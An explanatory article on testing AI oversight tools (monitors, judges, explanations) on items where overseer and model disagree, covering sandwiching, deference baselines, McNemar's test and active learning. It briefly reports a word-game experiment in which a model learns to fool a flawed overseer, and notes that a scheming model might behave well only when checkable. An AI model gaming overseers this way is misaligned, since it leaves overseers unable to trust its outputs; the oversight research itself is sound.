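# Testing AI oversight tools on the cases where models disagree

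## What it means to test oversight where models disagree

AI oversight is the practice of checking what an AI system says and does, and rejecting or correcting whatever is wrong. This gets harder as the system becomes more capable than whoever checks it, a problem researchers call scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. Researchers have proposed many methods to help. One proposal for finding out which of them work is to test them mainly on the cases where the checker and the AI system give different answers.

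The *overseen model* is the AI system being checked. The *overseer* is the person or trusted model responsible for checking it, and is often less capable than the overseen model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in ordinary use, the overseer is a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. An *oversight tool* is anything that helps the overseer reach a verdict.

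A *monitor* watches the overseen model as it works and flags possible problems. If a coding assistant can run commands on someone's laptop, a monitor might read each command first and hold back one that would delete a folder of photographs. Developers run much larger versions. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal signals), followed by a reviewing model, an investigative agent, and finally human responders.

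A *judge* gives a verdict on an answer or picks between rival answers. Someone who gets conflicting tax advice from two chatbots might paste both replies into a third and ask which is right. In research on debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, the judge is usually also the overseer.

An *explanation* gives the overseer reasons for a model's answer. For example, an email filter might mark a message as a scam and highlight the phrases that led it to do so. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) describes such highlighting as one use of feature importance, a family of methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to the output.

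Testing any of these tools requires an answer from the overseen model, an answer from the overseer working unaided, and a *reference label*, which is the answer scored as correct. The *disagreement set* contains the inputs on which the unaided overseer and the overseen model give different answers. The rest form the *agreement set*, which includes any *shared errors*, where both give the same wrong answer.

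The two sets can't be defined without the overseer's unaided answer, which is easy to forget to record. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. If a person sees the advice before deciding and gives the same answer as the AI, nobody can tell whether the advice changed their mind.

### Where the reference labels come from

If the overseen model has more knowledge than the overseer, someone else has to supply the reference labels. The usual solution is *sandwiching*, a design that Bowman and colleagues take from a 2021 proposal by Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then use the oversight tool being tested to try to get reliable work out of the model, without consulting the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take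 part only at the end, when they score the result.

The experiment is informative because the non-experts are not allowed expert help. This puts them in the position everyone would be in with a model too capable for any human to check, except that experts can catch their mistakes afterwards. Bowman and colleagues give the example of people with no clinical training trying to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a medical text. The non-experts work until they are convinced they have succeeded, the experts grade their work, and the researchers revise the tool and start again. The aim is a tool that works on the first attempt, without expert grading to guide revisions.

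In practice, researchers often replace the people with language models or answer keys. Bowman and colleagues themselves used exam questions with an answer key in place of experts. Ansh, in a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests letting a weaker language model play the human while the experimenters withhold the true answers. In their main experiment, on writing requirements for websites, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, used one language model as the non-expert user and another to check the finished document against a list of requirements drawn from a real site. They also ran checks with human users and judges. Such substitutes make experiments cheaper, but the reference label is only as good as the model or answer key that produced it.

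A toy case shows what reference labels buy. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a model learns to give clues in a simplified word game, and the overseers are short programs that estimate how many words each clue will win. One flawed overseer skips two of the four words that a clue must avoid. The model trained under it gave clues that this overseer valued at 4.22 words on average, when they really won 2.78. The experimenters then added a reward for fooling the overseer, designed to have no effect wherever the flawed overseer and a flawless reference overseer agreed. The estimate barely moved, to 4.00, while the real score fell to 1.73. Only the reference exposes that gap. (The disagreement in this experiment is between the overseer and the reference, so it marks the overseer's mistakes directly. A disagreement between overseer and overseen model shows only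 that at least one of them is wrong.)

Sandwiching stops working when no expert is more capable than the model. Ansh proposes running it in fields that are easy to check but otherwise resemble the ones that matter, and warns that a scheming model might tell the two apart and behave well only where an answer key exists. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes asking narrow specialists which answers are wrong. A cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease may still be able to rule out heart disease, and the paper derives an unbiased estimate of a model's accuracy from enough labels of this kind. This helps with questions that have many possible answers, but not with yes/no questions, where ruling out one option already gives the answer.

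### Four cases for a yes/no question

Suppose an overseer and an overseen model each answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions, such as whether a given change to a program opens a security hole. Each item falls into one of four cases:

| | Overseer right | Overseer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 660 | 240 | 900 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Suppose the overseer is 70% accurate and the model 90% on 1,000 items. They disagree on 280 items, 240 where only the overseer is wrong and 40 where only the model is wrong. They agree on the other 720, including 60 that both get wrong. If their mistakes were independent, they would share about 30 errors (10% of the overseer's 300). The example uses twice that number because it assumes some questions are hard for everybody.

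When two models disagree on a question with only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. Multiple-choice questions add a fifth case, in which the models disagree and both are wrong, so even a perfect method of choosing between them gives a wrong answer.

Suppose the overseer keeps every answer the model agrees with, and let *s* be the share of disagreements that the overseer settles correctly with a tool's help. Overall accuracy is then 66% + 28% × *s*. An overseer who ignores the model has *s* = 40/280, about 14%, and scores 70%. An overseer who copies the model has *s* = 240/280, about 86%, and scores 90%. The maximum score, reached by settling every disagreement correctly, is 94%, because the 60 shared errors remain.

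The score from always accepting the overseen model's answer is the *deference baseline*. It takes no skill and no tool, and it is surprisingly hard to beat. Suppose an explanation leads the overseer to side with the model on 200 of the 240 items where only the model is right, and also on 30 of the 40 where only the overseer is right. The overseer now settles 210 of the 280 disagreements correctly:

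| Overseer's rule | Right on the 280 disagreements | Right on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep own answer | 40 (14%) | 70% |
| Use the explanation | 210 (75%) | 87% |
| Accept the model's answer | 240 (86%) | 90% |
| Settle every disagreement correctly | 280 (100%) | 94% |

With the explanation, the overseer does much better than their own 70%, but three points worse than they would by deferring to the AI. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) includes a weak judge answering alone as a minimum that oversight methods should ideally exceed. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the better of the human alone and the AI alone as its baseline, and notes that many studies have found human-AI teams performing worse than the AI alone.

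Guo and colleagues also define an upper benchmark, the score an ideally rational person would get by using all the available information to choose between the two answers. In the example, that benchmark is between 90% and 94%. If nothing in the available information identifies the 40 items where the model is wrong and the overseer is right, the rational policy is to defer to the model every time, and a tool that only presents the same information better cannot improve on that policy.

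Published results look different against this baseline. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ways for a weak judge to learn from two stronger AI consultants. They kept only the 620 questions on which the consultants disagreed and exactly one was right, so the consultants' accuracies sum to 100%. In their new protocol, the consultants may change their minds and look for the point that divides them. The judge was right 62.1% of the time on average with this protocol, against 49.2% with debate. Always siding with the better consultant would have scored 64.6%. The protocol beat the better consultant for one pair of models (67.6% against 64.9%) but not for the other (56.5% against 64.4%). Within each pair, the same model was more accurate on all three benchmarks, so a modest track record would have been enough to identify the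 better consultant. The questions that divide two consultants are a different set from those that divide an overseer and the model it oversees.

### A strong and a weak form of the proposal

In its strong form, the proposal is that agreements are uninformative and a test should ignore them. Research on human reliance comes closest to this position. Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance on an AI as the probability of ending up with its recommendation given that the two initially differ, and leave it undefined where they coincide. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) likewise treat cases of initial agreement as invalid for measuring reliance in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a study that asked 46 people to tell colds, influenza and dengue apart with an AI tool's help. They follow Schemmer and colleagues in separately scoring how often people switch when the AI is right and they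 are wrong, and how often they hold firm when they are right and the AI is wrong. The overseer with the explanation scores 200/240, or 83%, on switching and 10/40, or 25%, on holding firm. An overseer who always deferred to the AI would score 100% and 0%.

Leaving out the agreements helps because it keeps shared errors from counting as over-reliance. That overseer makes 130 mistakes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out common definitions in which accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Under these definitions, 90 of the mistakes are over-reliance (the 60 shared errors and 30 bad switches) and only 40 are under-reliance, which suggests that the overseer should trust the model less. Yet trusting it completely would have scored higher. Guo and colleagues report the same contradiction in published experiments. It disappears within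 the disagreement set, where the overseer makes 30 mistakes of over-reliance and 40 of under-reliance.

For the strong form to hold for oversight in general, and not just for reliance, the tester's question must also be comparative. Reference labels on the 280 disagreements alone are enough to show that the model beats the overseer by exactly 20 points, which is also why paired statistical tests use only such items. But with only those labels, the model's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 24% to 96%, depending on how many of the 720 agreements are correct.

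The tool must also leave shared answers alone, or every tool under comparison must affect them equally. A monitor that caught 30 of the 60 shared errors and wrongly overturned 10 of the 660 correct agreements would add two points of accuracy. That is half of what settling every disagreement correctly could add to the deference baseline, but a test confined to disagreements would not count it. If a monitor overturned a tenth of the correct agreements, it would lose 6.6 points, and the test would miss that too. Schemmer and colleagues set aside cases where the final answer departs from one that person and AI shared, on the ground that these concern collaboration more than reliance, though they grant that such cases matter for team performance. An advocate of the strong form would need a separate argument for setting them aside in oversight, showing that shared errors are either rare and harmless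 or someone else's job to catch.

The weak form of the proposal is to spend most reference labels on disagreements and keep some for agreements. This version is less demanding, but it still depends on costs. Finding the 280 disagreements takes 1,000 unaided answers from the overseer, which are cheap when the overseer is a model but may cost more than the labels when it is a person. To justify that cost, each label has to be more useful. It probably is for testing a tool meant to beat deference, because the overseer is right and the model wrong on only about 4 of 100 items drawn at random, compared with about 14 of 100 drawn from the disagreement set.

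Those labels have to be accurate on the very questions where people and models disagree. An expert who mislabels 5% of these questions would, on average, credit the overseer with 50 wins instead of 40, because mistakes on the 240 questions the model got right would outnumber mistakes on the other 40.

The labels on agreements must come from a random draw, and each label must be weighted by the number of items it represents, which is called *importance weighting*. If 160 labels are drawn at random from the disagreements and 40 from the agreements, each disagreement label represents 1.75 items and each agreement label represents 18. A sample of 40 agreements should contain about three shared errors. Finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate of overall accuracy by 1.8 points, close to half the difference in accuracy between deference and settling every disagreement correctly.

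## Why only disagreements can rank two systems

A tester who only wants to know which of two systems is more accurate needs no labels on the items where they agree. Suppose systems A and B answer the same *n* items. Let *b* be the number that only A gets right, *c* the number that only B gets right, and *d* the number that both get right. A's accuracy is (*b* + *d*)/*n* and B's is (*c* + *d*)/*n*, so A leads by

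(*b* − *c*)/*n*

Items that both systems get right add equally to their scores, and items that both get wrong add to neither, so the lead depends only on the items that exactly one system gets right, counted in *b* and *c*. The two systems must have given different answers on those items, so all of them belong to the disagreement set. In the example of 1,000 yes/no questions, labels on the 280 disagreements were therefore enough to establish the model's 20-point lead over the overseer. On multiple-choice questions, the systems can disagree and both be wrong, and those items need labels even though they don't affect the lead.

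*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) contains an accidental demonstration. It compares ways of getting language models to turn written problems into formal code, partly on 300 planning problems from an existing benchmark. In 58 of these a bug had garbled the text, and every model failed them under every method. Once the researchers repaired the text, the baseline accuracy of two Claude models rose by 17.3 and 16.3 points, but the ranking of the methods stayed the same. (It could have changed, since the methods were now free to differ on the repaired problems.)

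### McNemar's test

A lead on the tested items may still be due to luck. The standard check is a test the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If two systems are equally accurate, an item that only one of them gets right is as likely to favour A as B. The count *b* then behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

An appendix to *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* gives a small example. On 20 items, an old and a new method are both right on 7 and both wrong on 4. Only the new method is right on 8, and only the old one on 1, so the new method leads by 7/20, or 35 percentage points. If the methods were equally good, each of the nine disagreements would be like a fair coin toss. Nine tosses have 512 possible sequences, of which one has no heads and nine have exactly one. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 8 to 1,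 in either direction, is therefore 2 × 10/512, or 0.039. This calculation doesn't use the 11 agreements. With 11,000 agreements, the lead would shrink to a fraction of a percentage point, but the evidence that the new method is better would be just as strong.

For larger counts, researchers often use an approximation, (|*b* − *c*| − 1)²/(*b* + *c*), and treat values above 3.84 as significant at the 5% level. The 8-to-1 split scores 36/9 = 4.0, just over the threshold. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this approximation to compare language models on pairs of sentences.

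The same lead can be strong or weak evidence that one model is better. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) compares two ways the disagreements between two models could split, 11 to 1 and 25 to 15. Both put the first model ahead by ten items. Equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 about 0.6% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time.

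Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use a one-sided version of the test to check whether making a language model cheaper to run has reduced its accuracy. They point out that comparing two overall accuracies as if they came from separate samples wastes information. For two models that each score about 50% and differ in correctness on 10% of items, this comparison overstates the uncertainty of the difference by a factor of about 2.2. Their paired test could detect drops as small as 0.3 points.

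They also show that, at least in large samples, deleting the agreements doesn't change the power of the test, because the lead grows just enough to offset the smaller sample. In the running example, a 20-point lead on 1,000 items becomes a 71-point lead on 280, with the same signal-to-noise ratio. They recommend leaving out items on which the two models are unlikely to differ, and they cut MMLU-Pro, a large exam-style benchmark, by almost half while keeping most of the useful items. They add that the agreements still matter for interpreting the accuracies themselves.

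### Choosing which items to label

*Active Comparison of Prediction Models* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2012) works out how best to compare two trained models when the tester has a large pool of unlabelled inputs but can label only some of them. The tester draws each input *x* with a chosen probability q(x), rather than labelling a random sample as is usual, and then weights the result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of meeting that input in ordinary use. This is the general form of importance weighting, in which an input drawn at three times its natural rate counts for a third as much. Each model's estimated error rate is the weighted sum of its errors divided by the sum of the weights.

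They look for the q(x) that gives a statistical test the best chance of detecting a real difference. For large samples, this turns out to be the choice that makes the estimated difference most precise. Their Theorem 1 gives it as

q(x) ∝ p(x) · √E[(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂ − Δ)²]

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two models' losses on the input, Δ is the true difference between their average losses, and E averages over the labels the input might have. Put simply, an input deserves more draws if its result is likely to be far from the average result. The tester doesn't know the labels or Δ in advance, so the method estimates both from the models' own predicted probabilities. A poor estimate costs extra labels but doesn't bias the result in large samples, because the weights correct for whatever q(x) the tester used.

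The formula is easier to read for yes/no questions with zero-one loss, meaning a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Where the two models agree, their losses are equal and the square root is just |Δ|. Where they disagree, it lies between 1 − |Δ| and 1 + |Δ|, and is highest where the less accurate model is likely to be right. A tester who treats both labels as equally likely gets an estimated Δ of zero. The agreements then drop out, and the rule is to draw uniformly from the inputs on which the two predictions differ. (The active-learning algorithms A² and IWAL make the same draw when they have only two models to choose from.)

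The general formula gives agreements some weight to keep the estimate on the right scale. The estimator divides by the sum of the sampled weights, which stands in for the size of the whole pool. If a tester drew only disagreements, that sum would represent only the disagreement set, and the model's lead over the overseer would come out at 71 points instead of 20.

But the tester already knows the scale, because counting how often two systems differ takes no labels. Sawade (2013), in *Active Evaluation of Predictive Models*, notes that multiplying the disagreement-only estimate by the share of the pool on which the systems differ gives the overall difference. Here that is 71.4 × 0.28 = 20 points. This is a stratified estimate, which treats agreements and disagreements separately, and the agreements contribute zero.

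Knowing the disagreement rate is worth a lot in the running example. Suppose the tester can afford 100 labels, draws with replacement, and can't tell in advance which disagreements the overseer will win:

| How the tester draws 100 items | Expected labels on agreements | Standard error of the 20-point lead |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly from all items | 72 | 4.9 points |
| By Theorem 1, with weights | 37 | 3.9 points |
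| From disagreements only, scaled by the known 28% | 0 | 2.0 points |

Theorem 1 is optimal only for an estimator that must infer the scale from its sample. When two systems are almost equally accurate, Δ is close to zero and the last two rows give nearly the same values. These comparisons also need the most labels.

Sawade and colleagues repeated each comparison 5,000 times and counted how often their method picked the better model. With two models, it matched the success rate of random sampling with 70% to 90% fewer labels. These two-model tests covered spam filters trained on older and newer emails, and regression models, which predict a number, on the Abalone data set and an inverse-dynamics task. The method needed about 70% fewer labels to choose among 13 programs that detect cars in photographs, and 60% to 85% fewer to choose among several regression models. With two models, their simplified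 rules, including the uniform draw from disagreements, did almost as well as the full formula. When they made two models equally accurate by randomly swapping predictions between them, the method produced no extra false positives.

These savings won't transfer directly to other comparisons. For classification, drawing only from disagreements saves labels in proportion to how often the systems agree, so it would save 72% in the running example but only 20% for two systems that differ on 80% of items. In regression, two models almost never make identical predictions, so the saving comes from favouring items where the predictions differ most. The saving also depends on how it is measured. When Sawade let each method stop as soon as it found a significant difference, up to a limit of 800 labels, active comparison on the Abalone data saved only about a third of the labels, using 362 on average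 against 545 for random sampling. However, it reached significance in 83% of runs, against 52% for random sampling.

### Comparing language models

*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to choosing among many language models. Free-text answers are rarely identical, so the method measures how similar they are and selects queries for labeling where the models most likely to be the best give dissimilar answers. Across 23 datasets and 156 models, it found the best model with 14.9% to 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. On 17 of the datasets, that alternative was a simple rule that selects the queries with the least agreement between models.

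A version of Sawade's method, adapted to language models, generally improved more slowly. This may be because the original gives every pair of models equal weight, even though a disagreement between two models that are no longer contenders doesn't help to find the best one. *Label-efficient model selection for pretrained classifiers* (Kasper, 2024) had already found that a method focused on the likely winners beat active comparison on image classifiers and other models. At best, the focused method needed a quarter as many labels as the next best method.

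The method of Durmazkeser and colleagues picks the model with the highest average score on the labelled queries, without importance weights. Early in a run, those queries can be a misleading sample. When the method had enough labels to find the best model 70% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it chose a model at least 14.4% worse than the best in its unluckiest 5% of runs. For random sampling with the same number of labels, the figure was 2.4%.

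*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) compares models using weighted losses. Queries arrive one at a time, and the method decides at random whether to ask for a label, with a higher probability when the models' answers diverge. It then divides each observed loss by that probability. If all the models give the same answer, the probability is zero. This doesn't distort the comparison, because skipping a shared answer leaves the same loss out of every model's total, and the method doesn't divide those totals by the sum of the weights. Across 10 datasets and more than 130 models, the method needed up to 72% fewer labels than competing methods.

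### Which disagreements rank oversight tools

The ranking of two oversight tools depends on the items where the overseer reaches different verdicts with the two tools, not on the items where the overseer and the overseen model disagree. In the formula (*b* − *c*)/*n*, *b* now counts the items that the overseer gets right only with one tool, and *c* counts those it gets right only with the other.

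If every tool keeps the answers the models share, the tools can differ only where the models disagree, so those cases are enough to rank them. Deference also keeps shared answers.

Suppose a tool leads the overseer to the right verdict on 252 of the 280 disagreements, while deference gets 240 right. The 12-item difference is 1.2 points on all 1,000 items (91.2% against 90%) and 4.3 points on the disagreement set (90% against 85.7%). Both figures describe the same 12 items, so the larger one is not stronger evidence. Anyone who publishes the larger figure should also give the disagreement rate, so that readers can convert it to a difference on all items.

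How strongly a lead favors the tool over deference depends on how many disagreements produced it. The two differ only where the tool leads the overseer to reject the model's answer. If the overseer rejects 12 answers and is right every time, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0005. If the overseer rejects 68 answers and is right 40 times and wrong 28 times, the lead is still 12 items, but the p-value is about 0.18. To compare the tool with deference, the tester needs labels only for those 12 or 68 items, not all 280.

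Ranking two tools on disagreements alone can give the wrong order if one of them also overturns answers that the overseer and model share. Suppose a second tool treats agreements like the monitor described earlier, correcting 30 shared errors and wrongly overturning 10 correct answers, but gets only 246 of the disagreements right. It scores 92.6% overall. The first tool gets 6 more items right on the disagreement set but 14 fewer on the full 1,000, so a tester who labelled only the disagreements would choose the wrong tool. Labelling the items where the two tools' verdicts differ would avoid the mistake, because they include the 40 overturned agreements, but the tester would have to run both tools on every item. The problem can arise with a monitor that reads every action, but not with a judge that sees only conflicting answers, since it has no shared answers to overturn.

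*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements to compare ten reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and so act as automatic judges. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, Luo and colleagues took the ten pairs of answers on which the two models differed most and had Claude Sonnet 4 decide which answer was better. This took 450 judgments, compared with 10,000 to judge every pair of answers. On a sample of 200 pairs of answers, Claude's choices matched the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a similar method to have people evaluate eight language models.

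The resulting ranking differed substantially from that of RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark. It was also stable across five runs, while random samples of the same size gave much noisier rankings. This stability doesn't show that the order is right for ordinary use, because the method selects only the largest disagreements and so ranks the reward models on extreme cases. Importance weights can't correct for this, because most disagreements had no chance of selection. The last-placed reward model matched Claude's choice in only 24.9% of the selected cases, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, but this figure doesn't measure its general accuracy.

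### Why other rates do not carry over to deployment

A set of test items can rank systems correctly without accurately measuring how good each one is. *Measuring Discrimination to Boost Comparative Testing for Multiple Deep Learning Models* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example: three models get four, three and two of six items right. Two well-chosen items are enough to rank them correctly, but their scores on those two are 100%, 50% and 0%.

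This matters especially for monitors because of the base-rate problem. A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how common bad outputs are. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. On the disagreement set of the running example, where the model is wrong on one item in seven, 93% of the flags would be correct. If only one output in 1,000 is bad in deployment, about 7% of the flags would be correct. The monitor's error rates are the same in both settings, but good outputs are so much more common in deployment that false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

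A tester who knows the deployment base rate can recalculate the precision, but only if the monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. They may well not, because disagreements are not typical items. Say a monitor flags 32 of the 40 model errors in the disagreement set and 24 of the 240 correct answers. Among the agreements, it flags 12 of the 60 shared errors and 33 of the 660 correct answers:

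| | Disagreement set | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors caught | 80% | 44% |
| Correct answers wrongly flagged | 10% | 6.3% |
| Flags that are correct | 57% | 44% |

Testing on disagreements alone would make this monitor look much better at catching errors than it is, and also more prone to false alarms.

Importance weighting can recover the right-hand column, as long as the agreements had some chance of selection. It adds noise, because each of the few labels on agreements carries a large weight. Later methods for testing a single model try to use labels more efficiently. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that these methods use a second model to guide the choice of items as labels come in, and account for never drawing the same item twice.

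A published benchmark can carry the same bias. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) tests whether language models can infer attributes of a speaker from text in several languages. It deliberately included extra items on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had disagreed with the original annotations, had people relabel them, and later tested Claude on the resulting set. The paper cautions readers about Claude's scores for this reason. Such a set works well for comparing Claude with the original annotators, but it is less fair for comparing Claude with another model, because it under-represents items where Claude agreed with the annotators and the other model did not.

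## What active learning shows about querying disagreements

The simplest use of disagreements is to choose between two fixed systems. Since the early 1990s, machine-learning researchers have studied a harder problem, in which an algorithm must find a good classifier (a rule that assigns a label to each input) in a huge set of candidates. In *active learning*, the algorithm chooses which inputs an expert should label from a large unlabelled pool, whereas in *passive learning* the expert labels a random sample. Many active-learning methods request labels where the candidates disagree, so their results are evidence about when doing so helps.

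### Query by committee

The idea goes back to 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a "principle of maximal disagreement" in *Query by Committee*. They train several models on the same labelled examples, look for an input that half of the models label positive and half negative, and request its true label. The models are picked at random from all those that fit the labels so far, so an even split suggests that either label will rule out about half of all the models that fit. Labelling a random input rules out fewer and fewer models as learning proceeds, because the remaining ones already agree on most inputs.

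In the two toy problems that Seung and colleagues analysed, the error eventually fell exponentially with the number of labels, whereas with random inputs it fell only in inverse proportion to that number. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that a committee of two is enough for an exponential fall if each query yields at least some fixed amount of information on average.

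Querying disagreements reduces the number of labels needed, but finding the disagreements takes time. Seung and colleagues screened random inputs until the models in their committee disagreed, and the time this took grew in inverse proportion to the error rate. Testers of oversight tools also have to search longer as disagreements become rarer.

### The Cohn-Atlas-Ladner algorithm

*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) traces the main family of disagreement-based algorithms to one that Cohn, Atlas and Ladner published in 1994. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, a survey of the field, calls it CAL. The algorithm keeps every candidate that is consistent with the labels so far, a set known as the *version space*, and takes inputs one at a time:

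1. Look at the next unlabelled input.
2. If all the remaining candidates give it the same label, accept that label and go back to step 1.
3. If they differ, request the true label.
4. Discard every candidate that got it wrong, and go back to step 1.

This works if one of the candidates is perfect. The perfect candidate always survives, so any answer that all the survivors share must be right.

The standard example has inputs on a line. Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the right answer is "yes" from some unknown cutoff upwards. The candidates are all the possible cutoffs, and the true one is 0.62. The first five inputs might go like this:

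| Input | Do the candidates differ? | True label requested | Cutoffs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Yes | "No" | 0.30 to 1 |
| 0.80 | Yes | "Yes" | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| 0.15 | No, all answer "no" | None | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| 0.90 | No, all answer "yes" | None | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| 0.55 | Yes | "No" | 0.55 to 0.80 |

After three labels, the remaining candidates differ only on inputs between 0.55 and 0.80. This range is the *disagreement region*, and it contains a quarter of the inputs if they are spread evenly.

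To reach an error rate of ε, a passive learner needs about 1/ε labels. An active learner can collect 1/ε unlabelled inputs, sort them, and request the label of the middle one. That label shows which half contains the cutoff, and the learner repeats the process on that half. This takes about log₂(1/ε) labels. According to Dasgupta, reaching an error rate of one in a million takes a passive learner a million labels and an active learner about 20.

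CAL requests a label for any input in the disagreement region, which works almost as well as picking the middle input. The millionth input needs a label only if it is closer to the cutoff than every earlier input on its side, and the probability of that is about two in a million. If the cutoff is near the middle, CAL requests about 27 labels in the first million inputs.

### The disagreement coefficient

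CAL saves labels only if the disagreement region shrinks quickly as the worse candidates drop out. In 2007 Steve Hanneke introduced a number that measures this, the *disagreement coefficient*. Define the distance between two classifiers as the share of inputs on which they differ. Let h* be the best candidate, and let B(h*, r) be all the candidates within distance r of it. DIS(B(h*, r)) is then the set of inputs on which at least two of these candidates differ. The coefficient is

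θ = sup P[DIS(B(h*, r))] / r, over all r > 0

The disagreement region can be large even when every remaining candidate differs from the best one on at most 1% of inputs. The region is small if the candidates all differ from the best one on the same inputs, but if each differs on different inputs, it can cover every input, and CAL then has to request every label.

Cutoffs on a line are the good case. Cutoffs within distance r of the best one can disagree only on points within r of it on either side, so the disagreement region has size 2r and θ is 2.

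The saving can disappear if the candidates are intervals, where the answer is "yes" between two points and "no" elsewhere. Suppose the true interval contains 1% of inputs. A tiny interval somewhere else differs from it on barely more than 1% of inputs, and tiny intervals can lie anywhere, so the disagreement region is the whole line and θ is at least 1/0.01 = 100. CAL has to request a label for every input until one lands in the true interval, which takes about 100 labels on average, as many as random sampling. The search speeds up only after that, and Dasgupta shows that it then behaves as if θ were 4.

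If one candidate is perfect, CAL needs at most about θ · *d* · log(1/ε) labels, ignoring smaller factors, where *d* measures how flexible the set of candidates is. Passive learning needs about *d*/ε. When θ is as large as 1/ε, CAL's guarantee is no better than passive learning's.

Rare failures of an AI system resemble the narrow interval, because they could be almost anywhere until someone finds the first example. In the lecture slides *Active Learning*, Langford suggests having people search for examples of rare classes and add them to the labelled set.

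Learning a ranking from pairwise preferences, which developers also use to train reward models, is another hard case. Ailon, Begleiter and Ezra (2012) report in *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications* that general-purpose methods relying only on the disagreement coefficient give no useful guarantees for this problem. They obtained such guarantees by estimating how much each candidate ranking's loss differs from that of one fixed reference ranking.

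### Noisy labels

A single wrong label can make CAL permanently discard the best candidate. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) fixed this with an algorithm called A² (for "agnostic active"), which makes no assumption about where the errors come from. A² labels a random batch from the disagreement region and, for each candidate, calculates a range that very probably contains its true error rate there. It discards a candidate only if the bottom of its range is above the top of another candidate's range. Once the remaining candidates disagree on less than half of the region, A² starts again on the smaller region.

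A² can ignore the rest of the inputs, because agreements don't affect which survivor is ahead.

Balcan and colleagues warn that most active-learning strategies are "noise seeking", because the most informative inputs often have the least reliable labels. To address this problem in committees, *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) proposes admitting only models that are nearly as accurate as the best one.

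Noise also limits how many labels active learning can save. Suppose the best candidate is wrong on a share ν of inputs, and the learner wants an error rate within ε of that. In the worst case, any active learner needs at least about *d*ν²/ε² labels, while a passive learner needs about *d*ν/ε². With ν at 10% and ε at 1%, those come to 100*d* and 1,000*d* labels, so the saving is at most about tenfold. That is useful but far smaller than the million-to-20 ratio of the noiseless cutoff.

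Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) that this kind of saving is available for every set of candidates. Earlier guarantees multiplied the main term by the disagreement coefficient or a similar factor, which the new algorithm removes. But the main term is zero when the best candidate is perfect, so the theorem doesn't help with the narrow interval.

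Active learning may also start saving labels only late in training. Dasgupta describes a synthetic test with ten-dimensional inputs, in which the best candidate had 5% error. The active learner needed 50 labels to reach an error rate that took the passive learner about 500. But the two did equally well until the error fell to about 8%, so the whole benefit came in the last three percentage points. The test also decided which candidates to keep by using the best candidate's true error count, which no real learner would know.

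### When every candidate is wrong

Many practical methods fit one classifier and request labels for the inputs nearest its boundary, without tracking a version space. Dasgupta shows how this can go wrong even with unlimited labels. In the example, the inputs lie in four groups along a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the total. The correct label is "no" in the first group and "yes" in the second and fourth. In the third, it is "no" for the left half and "yes" for the right half.

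The best cutoff is just before the second group, with 2.5% error. But a small initial sample is likely to come entirely from the two large groups. A cutoff fitted to that sample falls in the third group, and so does every later query. The learner settles on a cutoff in the middle of that group, with 5% error, and never requests a label in the second group, where it misclassifies every input. This is *sampling bias*, meaning that the labelled examples no longer represent the inputs.

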